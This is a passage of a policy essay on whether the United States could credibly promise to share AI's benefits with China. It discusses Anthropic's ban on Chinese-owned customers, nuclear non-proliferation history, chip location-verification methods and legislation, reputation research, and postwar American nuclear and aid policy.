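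TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes the ban as the first public move by a major American AI company to exclude customers by ownership. That is more accurate than Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), which calls it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China and overlooks the existing regional exclusions. The ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Accepting that loss suggests that the company takes the danger seriously, though the ban also denies its competitors a useful tool.

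The ban matters for the promise to share because Dario Amodei runs the company. In February 2025 he had proposed renting China access to models for uses such as developing cancer drugs, with the dangerous uses blocked. Seven months later, his company excluded customers for being Chinese-owned, regardless of what they did, and announced no exception for medical research. The company could have offered, on a small scale, the version of sharing he considered safe, though he could reply that he was describing what the United States might do from a secure lead.

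At the upper levels, the government makes most of the decisions. Even the better chips it licenses come with conditions, including checks on customers and safeguards against remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The November rule also removed the diffusion rule's control on model weights, but that makes little practical difference to China while American companies keep their best weights secret.

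### What the nuclear bargain delivered

Governments have tried before to share a technology's benefits while withholding its most dangerous capability. In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and the United States supplied research reactors and training to dozens of countries. Some of the dangerous capability spread as well. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian research reactor that used American heavy water.

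The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the offer into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, Article IV affirmed their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed the parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

Article IV does not mention enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope used in both reactors and bombs. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent and weapons need about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce either. After India's test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 1978 guidelines called for restraint in selling enrichment technology. The group tightened them in 2011. A country that kept its promises could usually buy a reactor and fuel, but rarely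 a plant to make the fuel.

This arrangement has delivered benefits. About 30 countries generate nuclear power, and many more use radioactive materials in medicine. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States and bought four South Korean reactors, which now produce about a quarter of its electricity.

Other recipients felt cheated. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for decades, but it stopped after Congress passed a law in 1978 requiring inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had a contract for the fuel. Iran, which had signed the treaty, invested in a French-led enrichment company in the 1970s and received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials later cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at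 home. That explanation is incomplete, because the revolutionary government had itself canceled much of the nuclear program and later built an enrichment plant in secret.

Dennis and colleagues write that the treaty's restrictions improved global security but also created lasting and increasingly contentious inequalities between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The treaty recognized China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so nobody asked it to accept civilian nuclear power in exchange for giving up weapons. Under a lead-then-share strategy, the United States would ask China to accept the kind of position in AI that the treaty gave non-nuclear states.

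### Objections to sharing without capability

One difficulty is that models, like chips, have overlapping peaceful and dangerous uses. Dennis and colleagues accept that separating out the capabilities most relevant to national security could be hard, and that the remaining capabilities might have limited value.

Their answer is "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers, limits how far customers can modify it, and enforces rules on its use. No filter is perfect, but the overlap is smaller for finished products, since a cancer drug, for example, can't be used to target weapons. A government could still object that any benefit makes a rival richer and therefore stronger, but a government that applies this standard could share almost nothing and should not promise to share AI's benefits.

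Developers can also use a strong model's answers to train a weaker rival to imitate it, which is called distillation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer needs a million answers of 5,000 tokens each. At $5 per million tokens, the 5 billion tokens would cost $25,000. The ministry in the earlier example would use almost five times as many tokens in a year, so a provider can't identify distillation from the volume of requests alone.

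Providers can look for suspicious patterns in requests and hide the model's detailed reasoning, but a patient customer may still be able to copy the model. A developer still needs chips to train and run the copy, which usually remains weaker than the original. But if the leader is only a few months ahead, even a partial copy could erase much of that lead. Dennis and colleagues also cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and encourages the country that is behind to race. Sharing finished products avoids most of this problem.

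The remaining objection is that benefits without capability leave the recipient dependent. Dennis and colleagues write that if a leader breaks its promise, countries that had planned on the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before. A leader could also restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. The American government did something similar in 2025, when it blocked the H20 chip and then linked its release to the supply of Chinese magnets.

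Dennis and colleagues reply that benefit sharing will probably need mechanisms to hold the provider to its commitments, but they leave the design of those mechanisms largely open. As a reason for doubt, they note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid, a kind of promise that countries can break with almost no penalty.

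One possible model is the reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019 for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons, though it holds only enough for about one large reactor. An AI equivalent might be a pool of computing power under international control, which Dennis and colleagues compare to CERN, the European physics laboratory. But chips and models become outdated within a few years, so governments would have to keep replacing them, and the United States could refuse to sell the replacements.

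Publishing a model's finished results without sharing the model would avoid much of the dependence. Once a patent or scientific paper has disclosed a drug's structure, the leader can't take the knowledge back, and Chinese factories could make the drug when its patent expired. China would still have no say in which diseases the leader studied, and it would get no help with problems that need daily access to a model. So sharing benefits without capability seems feasible, but the safest version offers much less than full access to AI.

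### What each pattern tells China

Fear of a rival explains restrictions on the upper levels much better than it explains restrictions on all four. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sharer would restrict only the upper levels 60 percent of the time and all four levels 5 percent of the time, while a withholder would do so 45 and 35 percent of the time. A rival that starts out 30 percent confident that the leader is a sharer should become 36 percent confident after seeing restrictions on only the upper levels, but 6 percent confident after seeing restrictions on all four.

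US government policy is closer to restricting only the upper levels. Washington has left finished products to ordinary trade and has no general ban on Chinese use of American models. But government and company decisions together restrict three of the four levels for Chinese customers, although open-weight models, weaker chips and small rentals remain available.

The availability of finished products is also weaker evidence of generosity than it might seem. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish benefits that spread passively through markets from those that somebody deliberately shares. Selling China a medicine belongs in the first category, and even a country that wanted to withhold AI's benefits would do it for the money. So far, few products depend so heavily on frontier AI that refusing to sell them would give the United States much leverage. If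 AI begins to produce treatments that no other country can match, the United States' decisions about selling them will be much stronger evidence of its intentions.

The United States already shares some useful information with China despite distrust. Dennis and colleagues note that it shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space. The United States benefits too, because debris from a Chinese satellite can destroy an American one. Supervised access to models for disease surveillance might be comparable, since an outbreak in China can reach the United States. Offering that access now would give China better evidence about a later promise to share AI's benefits than continued sales of ordinary medicines do, because American officials and companies would have to accept some risk of misuse.

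## Verifying where chips are as a condition of access

BIS restricts chip exports partly because it cannot easily see where chips go or who uses them after delivery. Location verification would reduce that uncertainty and let BIS replace some bans with conditional licenses. A buyer that accepted the checks would get chips, and could buy more as long as it kept passing the checks.

Location checks would work better for some countries than for others. With Malaysia, the US government mainly fears that someone will move the chips to China, and a reliable location check would largely resolve that concern. A buyer in Shanghai, however, could keep a chip at its licensed location and still use it to train a frontier model or work for the Chinese army. A conditional license for China would therefore also require evidence of how the buyer uses the chips, which is much harder to get.

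### Locating a chip by signal delay

The leading technical method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes it as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It has three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
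3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually closer, because cables rarely run straight and signing takes time. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look closer would take a faster connection. Signals travel through the air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious regulator would assume the chip could be up to 1,500 km away.

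Whether that is accurate enough depends on geography. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to respond to a server there within 1.4 milliseconds to show the same thing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends dense networks of servers near the places where diversion is most likely. Even a dense network could not distinguish a hospital's data center from a military one in the same city.

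Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that annual range is the price of only about 370 chips, at the average Megaspeed paid. But chips can respond only when they are installed and online, so the method would miss diversion during shipping or storage. A capable attacker might also steal a chip's key, interfere with the network or take over a server.

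### Documents, inspections and registries

Avellar and Grunewald compare this method with others that could be in place within about a year. The accuracy column is based on their ratings of how effective each method would be.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Low, since software can do much of the reading | Every company that issued a document |
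| On-site inspection | High on the day of the visit | High, since it needs trained staff abroad | That the host has not staged the scene |
| Live video tour | Medium | Moderate | The camera and the video feed |
| Random return request | High | Moderate, since embassies need storage and trained staff | The registry, and that the returned chip is genuine |
| Signal delay | High for countries, but cannot identify a building | Low per chip | The chip's key and whoever runs the servers |

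Return requests depend on a chip registry, a central list of serial numbers and owners. BIS would pick chips from it at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Suppose a company has secretly sold 5 percent of its 10,000 chips. If BIS requests 50, the chance that the company still has all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so BIS would detect the diversion about 92 percent of the time. An American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s a year because of faults. At that rate, this company would replace 45 chips a year. One request for 50 chips a year would roughly double that number, which would be a tolerable burden.

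Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET have a lower opinion of return requests. Their *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that signal delay is the most robust and feasible method, with physical inspections to follow up leads. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only signal delay and inspections currently meet all four criteria. His team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay.

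CSET's doubts about return requests seem justified, since Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that an owner could send in a fake chip with the right serial number. Inspectors may also be shown fakes. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up nonworking replica servers for an inspection. Combining the methods makes deception harder, because a fake that fools an inspector can't sign a cryptographic challenge.

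### Hardware that proves how a chip is used

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a more ambitious proposal that could supply the evidence a license for China would need. They add a "guarantee processor" that monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip, and a sealed enclosure protects both processors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that the guarantee processor could count operations and produce signed records. An owner could then prove, without revealing its model or data, that it had not carried out a large training run. The device could also enforce rules, such as stopping after a set number of operations, and could erase its keys or disable itself if someone broke the seal.

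Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a simpler way to limit use. Chips would have fast links within a group of, say, 128, but very slow links to anything outside it. The slow links could carry a model's answers to users, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. A group of 128 H100s could run eight copies of DeepSeek's R1, but would need more than 60 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS could license chips with this restriction to serve Chinese customers, and they would contribute little to frontier training.

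Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical monitoring. Ansari regards limits built into chips as speculative, and notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. R1 has 67 times as many parameters, so slow connections would still be a serious obstacle to training a model of that size, though perhaps not for long.

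FlexHEGs are further from use. Ansari considers them technically plausible but says they still need research and development, and cites an estimate that comparable hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in 2024. They thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips, but they assumed strong political commitment, which neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown. If the longer estimate is right, the hardware would arrive well after the end of the two-year lead that Amodei thought was the most the United States could hope for.

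China would also have to trust the guarantee processor. In *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rivals could design it together, or that each side could supply its own and the device would lock if the two processors gave conflicting results. Both sides would watch the factories and test a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand and 1,000 compromised devices had been slipped in, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of those.

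### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is considering only location checks for now. The House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), one of the three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to add to the defense bill, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Commerce could keep records of each chip's location and user, and would have to study further security mechanisms, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Another draft, published by the House Rules Committee, would also have accepted regular on-site audits or, in some cases, certifications by American companies.

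Nvidia announced its own software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. TechInformed reports that customers install the software, which estimates the country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented the software as an optional service for managing data centers, and said its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. The company released it for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

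Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking.

On November 30, with Congress close to acting, Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Three days later, Jensen Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

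The software would be of limited use for a conditional license to China today. According to Nvidia, it can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. The H20 and H200, which Washington has licensed for China, belong to the older Hopper generation. But the early version was built for the H100, which is also a Hopper chip, and this suggests that the gap is in Nvidia's software rather than in the hardware.

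### The back-door dispute

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia vehemently denied the allegation, according to The Decoder.

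Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report, which relied on two people with direct knowledge. The trackers were in shipments at high risk of diversion to China, not built into Nvidia's chips, so they do not support the charge against the H20. But they gave Chinese buyers a reason to doubt that American authorities would disclose every form of tracking.

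The summons also suited Beijing, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext. Still, the worry has some basis. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Nvidia's software also went from optional to compulsory for some customers in less than a year, and a Chinese company could reasonably expect other features to become compulsory too.

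### What would make a check reassuring

A leader that intended to withhold AI's benefits would want location checks as much as one that intended to share them, because the checks make a ban easier to enforce. The demand for checks is therefore little evidence of either intention. China could learn more from the terms attached to the checks, and four terms would make the checks more reassuring.

First, the United States would publish the conditions, so that buyers knew the requirements before they paid and everyone could see if Washington changed them. Second, a buyer that passed the checks would get its chips automatically. A withholder would find this term the hardest to accept, because it would have to keep supplying a rival it wanted to exclude. If a sharer were three times as likely as a withholder to agree to this term, China's belief that it faced a sharer would rise from 0.30 to 0.56.

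Third, both sides could inspect the system. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, which would avoid a conflict of interest at Nvidia but would be unlikely to satisfy Beijing. China could run its own servers alongside the American ones, since checking a chip's signature does not require its secret key. The system should also collect as little data as possible. Signal delay can reveal only a chip's general location, whereas Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia data on how the chips are performing.

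Fourth, nobody would be able to switch the chips off remotely. Chips that China already has are among the few things the United States cannot take back, and an off-switch would turn them into dependency-based access. A chip that needs regular permission to keep working has the same problem. Ansari describes one scheme in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires, so the United States could cripple it by not renewing the license. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip would reduce this danger, but according to Ansari nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

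Giving up the off-switch creates a security risk. If a Chinese company passed every check for two years and then expelled the inspectors, Washington could only refuse to sell it more chips. That penalty would take effect slowly, as the old chips became outdated.

| Proposal | Published conditions | Automatic access | Inspection by both sides | No remote shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Yes | No | No | Requires none, but orders a study of further mechanisms |
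| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Partly | No | Partly, since the program customers install is open source | Yes, according to Nvidia |
| CSET's signal-delay system | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| FlexHEG agreement | Yes | If the parties agree to it | Yes | If the parties leave it out |

No current proposal meets all four conditions. A flexHEG agreement could, but the hardware does not exist yet. The AI diffusion rule came closest to automatic access because validated operators knew in advance how many chips they could have, but the rule excluded China and lasted four months.

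Washington could try a limited version without new hardware. It could offer a fixed number of chips, low enough that misuse would do little harm, to any Chinese civilian company that accepted signal-delay checks and joint inspections. Beijing might refuse, since it has already kept out most of the H200s that Washington licensed. If American officials expected a refusal, they could safely make the offer even if they did not intend to share AI's benefits, so China would learn little from it.

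## What today's policies reveal about a future dominant power

A rival can ask the same four questions about policies as different as a chip ban, an export program and a location check.

| Case | Cost to the leader | What it denied, and to whom | Would a sharer have done the same? | Can the leader undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War embargo | Small, since there was little trade to lose | Strategic goods to communist states, and all American trade to China | Yes for military goods, less likely for all trade | Yes, and it did when its interests changed |
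| Chip controls, 2022–2024 | Lost sales for American companies | The best chips and chipmaking tools, to all of China | Probably, but without aiming for an unlimited lead | Yes, but China cannot recover the lost years |
| China's self-reliance drive | None for the US; over $150 billion for China | China turned away American chips | Does not apply, since China acted | Washington cannot take back Chinese factories |
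| AI diffusion rule | Lost sales and goodwill | Large clusters and the best weights, to most countries | Perhaps, but the 7 percent limit is hard to explain | Yes, within four months |
| Licensed chip sales | Little, since the government took a share | The newest chips, to China | About as likely as a withholder | Yes, for future sales |
| AI exports program | Little, since customers pay | A place in the program, to Chinese companies | Yes, and so would a withholder | Services at once, delivered chips hardly at all |
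| Open-weight models | Small for a trailing developer, large for a leading one | The best American weights, to everyone | A cautious one might | Not once the weights are public |
| Remote-access rule | Lost sales and rentals | Large rentals, to Chinese companies | Probably, if it feared frontier training | Yes |
| Location verification | Small | Nothing by itself | Yes, and so would a withholder | Yes, and an off-switch would extend its control |

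In these cases, the American government gave up nothing that a government intent on keeping AI's benefits to itself would have refused to give up. It also kept the power to withdraw almost everything it allowed, except chips that customers already had and model weights that developers had already published.

The cases differ more in which countries were denied access. Fear explains the measures against China fairly well, so they reveal little about other motives. It explains less well why the diffusion rule capped chip exports to Switzerland. The restrictions have also narrowed. Washington once banned all trade with China, but today it leaves finished products such as medicines to the market.

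### From the race to its aftermath

These answers describe a leader that is still racing, but the promise to share takes effect only after the race. A rival therefore also has to estimate the chance, *r*, that the leader's present disposition will survive victory. If it doesn't survive, the rival is back to its starting belief:

chance of sharing after winning = *r* × belief from present conduct + (1 − *r*) × starting belief

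In the earlier example, the rival's belief started at 0.30, fell to 0.07 if the leader denied it medical AI, and rose to 0.63 if the leader made a sacrifice to share. If *r* is one half, the belief falls only to 0.18 or rises only to 0.47. Anyone who discounts today's denials as a poor guide to the future has to discount today's generosity just as much.

There are good reasons to think *r* is low. The officials who deny chips today may be out of office when the race ends. If they deny chips because they fear a rival, a secure lead should reduce that fear. Sharing may also become cheap. The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces, but it lets anyone use the civilian signal, including people in China, because an additional user costs it nothing. AI models need chips and electricity for every answer, so GPS is a better comparison for sharing published results,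 such as the design of a drug, than for sharing access to a model.

However, export controls could continue after the United States became dominant, because agencies and laws outlast the officials who created them. The American ban on trade with China continued for almost two decades after the Korean War. Dominance would also remove outside pressure to share AI's benefits, such as China's leverage over rare earths, and even a dominant country can still fear that a rival will emerge.

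Much of this disagreement is about whether a state's conduct comes from its circumstances or its character. Political scientists who study reputations for resolve, or willingness to stand firm, have argued over the same question for decades.

### Do states judge each other by past conduct?

Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, examined three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina. He tested deterrence theory, which holds that a state that backs down will look weak the next time, against an explanation from social psychology. According to the second, people attribute an adversary's behavior to its character when they dislike it and to circumstances when they welcome it. Leaders who see an adversary back down will therefore assume that the situation forced it to and will not expect it to do so again, so an adversary can get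 a reputation for resolve but not for weakness.

Daryl Press is more skeptical, having concluded that leaders judge a threat by current power and interests. He found that in the 1930s, Germany's leaders gave weight to warnings from London and Paris while Britain and France were militarily stronger, but stopped doing so once Germany gained the advantage. In the Cold War crises of 1958 to 1962, Soviet leaders repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet American and British officials took their threats more seriously as Soviet power grew.

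In *Fighting for Credibility* (2016), Harvey and Mitton reply that Mercer and Press refuted a theory nobody holds, that past behavior alone determines whether a threat is believable. Leaders need evidence of an adversary's interests, and past behavior is one source of it.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make the same point in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) and add that Press looked for evidence at the wrong time. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have used the adversary's record to form a view of its interests, and they spend their meetings on new information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister cited Britain's retreats from Suez and Rhodesia as signs that it would not fight. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would find no direct evidence of that reasoning.

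Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which countries other states challenged, using data on 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. They gave a country a score of 1 in the year after it yielded without using force, and reduced the score by 0.1 each year after that. They then estimated how the score affected the country's chance of being challenged again, controlling for military power, distance, alliances, democracy and its number of recent disputes.

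| What the country had done | Effect on its chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than doubled |
| The same, counting only challengers it had not yielded to | Rose by about 60 percent |
| Yielded over territory, counting only new challenges over territory | Rose more than fifteenfold |
| Yielded over something else, counting only new challenges over territory | Much smaller, and not statistically significant |

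Replacing the leader who had yielded made no detectable difference. Countries that had not won by force in ten years were 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than those that had done so the previous year.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also found the link between yielding and later challenges when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. This helps address the main worry about such statistics, that countries that yield may have other weaknesses that attract challengers. Their explanation of why the archives contain so little about reputation is also plausible, so their case seems stronger than Press's, though their data show what states did rather than what leaders thought.

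Experiments also suggest that a country's reputation can survive a change of leader. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, gave 1,804 Americans a scenario about two unnamed countries. Participants put the chance that a country would stand firm at 80 percent if it had done so before, and at 35 percent if it had backed down. When the earlier disputes had taken place under a different leader, past conduct still changed the estimate by 35 percentage points. A leader's own record mattered more if the leader had complete control of foreign policy. China may therefore attribute some of the recent chip decisions to President Trump, who has set the terms of sale himself, but it will probably attribute much of the record to the United States.

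### From resolve to generosity

Researchers know less about reputations for generosity than about reputations for resolve. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) criticize the field for concentrating on resolve and neglecting other kinds of reputation. Some research does examine reputations for honoring alliances, which are closer to a promise to share. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, cites findings that countries that honor their alliances attract more partners and get better terms than those that break their word.

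The result on territory suggests that such expectations carry over mainly between similar issues. By analogy, a country that has been denied chips should expect to be denied chips again, but it can infer less about whether it will be able to buy medicines. The inference is weaker still because a secure lead is a very different situation from a race.

Mercer's psychological theory suggests the opposite, though he doubts that reputations are worth fighting for. In his theory, a rival attributes actions it dislikes to the leading power's character and actions it welcomes to circumstances. If he is right, Beijing will hold the chip controls against the United States but give it little credit for the H200 sales, attributing them to circumstances such as commercial pressure or a need for minerals.

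This research measures how observers react to past conduct, but it doesn't show whether their expectations are accurate. A lead-then-share strategy also depends on what the leader goes on to do. The best available test of that is the United States after 1945, when it had the only atomic bombs and by far the largest economy.

### Britain and the bomb

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 brought British scientists into the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, New York. According to the Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister*, they agreed that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it.

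Roosevelt died the following April without telling anyone in his government about this promise, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. In November 1945 President Truman signed a new memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, describes how quickly that broke down. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked for help with plutonium production, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. Attlee complained that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war, and that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less where Britain stood to gain.

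Congress then made most sharing illegal. Senator Brien McMahon's bill on atomic energy originally allowed some exchange of scientific information. While Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and Congress changed the section on "dissemination" of information to one on "control". Truman signed the McMahon Act in August 1946. It covered civilian as well as military information, and people who passed on restricted data could face the death penalty. UK Defence Journal reports that McMahon apologized to Churchill in the early 1950s because Congress had not known of the Hyde Park agreement when it passed the law.

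Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. A limited agreement in 1948 gave the United States most of the available uranium and Britain some technical information. Exchanges almost stopped after 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Britain's program, confessed to spying for Moscow. Full cooperation resumed only with the Mutual Defense Agreement of 1958, after the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellites had made American officials feel vulnerable and Britain had built its own nuclear weapons.

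The United States did the reverse of leading first and sharing later. It cut off its closest ally while it had an atomic monopoly, and shared fully again after it no longer felt secure. Spying explains part of the delay, as do Pentagon doubts about whether Britain was a safe place for atomic plants. But Britain had helped create the technology and had a written promise, and China would have neither advantage in AI.

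The United States also made the Soviet Union an offer much like a lead-then-share strategy. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international agency control uranium mining and the production of bomb material. Once the agency was working, the United States would scrap its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which required it to accept international control first and trust the United States to disarm afterwards.

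### The Marshall Plan

The same government was generous with other things. From 1948 to 1951, it gave 16 Western European countries $13.2 billion in aid, mostly as grants, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Marshall Plan*. That was about 1 percent of American output over those years. Britain received about 26 percent of the money, France 18 percent and West Germany, a recent enemy, 11 percent, according to Saylor Academy.

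The United States had self-interested reasons for the Marshall Plan. Officials wanted export markets and feared that communist parties would win power in France and Italy. The Truman administration used Soviet intimidation in Europe to persuade a skeptical Congress. The plan is therefore strong evidence that a dominant power can share on a large scale, but it gives little reason to expect that one would do so without a rival.

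The United States also offered Marshall Plan aid to the Soviet Union and its satellites. Secretary of State George Marshall knew Congress would not pay for it, and he expected Stalin to refuse because participants had to open their economies to Western inspection. Stalin did refuse, and since Marshall had expected this, the offer is weak evidence of American motives.

*New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) uses newly opened archives to show that Soviet leaders at first hoped the plan would give them money to rebuild their country. As the details emerged, they came to see it as an attempt to pull Eastern Europe out of their control. They were partly right, since some of its planners did hope to draw Eastern European states toward the West. Parrish concludes that Stalin acted mainly out of fear of American economic power. Conditions that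 seem reasonable to the giver can look like an attack to the recipient. Beijing could see Amodei's 2026 condition that members reject AI-powered repression that way.

The years after 1991, when the United States had no serious rival, are a better test of its generosity without competition, and the results are mixed. American foreign aid fell from about 0.2 percent of national income in 1990 to about 0.1 percent in 2000. But in 2003 President George W. Bush launched a $15 billion program against AIDS, mostly in Africa. It gave medical aid to countries that could not threaten the United States and had little to offer in return.

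### What an observer could have predicted in 1944

Even someone who knew every secret in September 1944 would have wrongly predicted American policy toward Germany and Britain four years later. That month, at Quebec, Roosevelt and Churchill approved a plan to weaken Germany permanently. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes how large parts of the Ruhr and the Saar, Germany's industrial heartland, were to become farmland. A few days later, at Hyde Park, the two men promised lasting nuclear collaboration. But by the end of 1948, American money was helping to rebuild German industry, and American law barred most nuclear sharing with Britain.

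The observer would have done better to look at what the United States was already sharing instead of at the leaders' plans. Under Lend-Lease, its wartime aid program, the United States sent its allies about $50 billion worth of food, trucks, weapons and other supplies. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had persuaded Roosevelt to limit even what the British could learn, and Brown describes a standoff that lasted until the Quebec Agreement. The United States continued to share goods freely while guarding the decisive technology after the war was won and a new president had taken office.

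That habit would not have revealed who would receive the goods. The Soviet Union received about $11 billion of Lend-Lease supplies but no Marshall aid, while West Germany went from enemy to recipient in three years. But West Germany had been totally defeated and was under foreign occupation, so its example would not reassure the Chinese government.

This record covers only one country in one period, and hindsight makes it easy to pick out the clue that proved right. If the pattern holds for AI, a dominant United States would probably sell medicines and services widely but keep the means of building frontier models for itself and perhaps a few allies. Whether a country received generous terms would depend mostly on whom the United States feared by then.

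### Motives, staying power and recipients

A rival may want to infer a leading country's motives, whether it can keep a promise, and which countries it would share with. The postwar record shows that these are separate questions. Roosevelt may have been sincere at Hyde Park, but his promise did not bind Congress or even reach his successor. Truman's government had the motive and the means to give Europe billions, but its terms kept the Soviet bloc out.

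Suppose Beijing put the chance that American leaders would want to share AI's benefits at 0.6, the chance that the policy would then last at 0.6, and the chance that it would include China at 0.5. China would benefit only if all three happened, so the overall chance would be 0.18. In the earlier example, holding back under chip controls was worthwhile when the overall chance was above 0.75. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be about 0.91 to reach that level.

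The nine cases are most informative about whether the United States can keep a promise, because the executive branch dropped several of its own policies within months. A president could abandon a sharing policy just as easily unless a statute prevented it.

Today's policies also show how the United States treats different recipients. Since 2022, it has come to favor the Gulf states more and Singapore less as buyers, but it has ranked China last or nearly last under two presidents. China's position can change too, as it did when its access improved in the 1970s and 1980s, but that improvement required a shared enemy.

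The cases are least informative about motives, because fear, greed and commercial pressure could each explain most of them. The best evidence of motive is in details that a policy's stated purpose did not require, such as the aim of keeping the largest possible lead. A Chinese official could believe that Americans mean well and still refuse to rely on them, without contradiction.

### China as the possible leader

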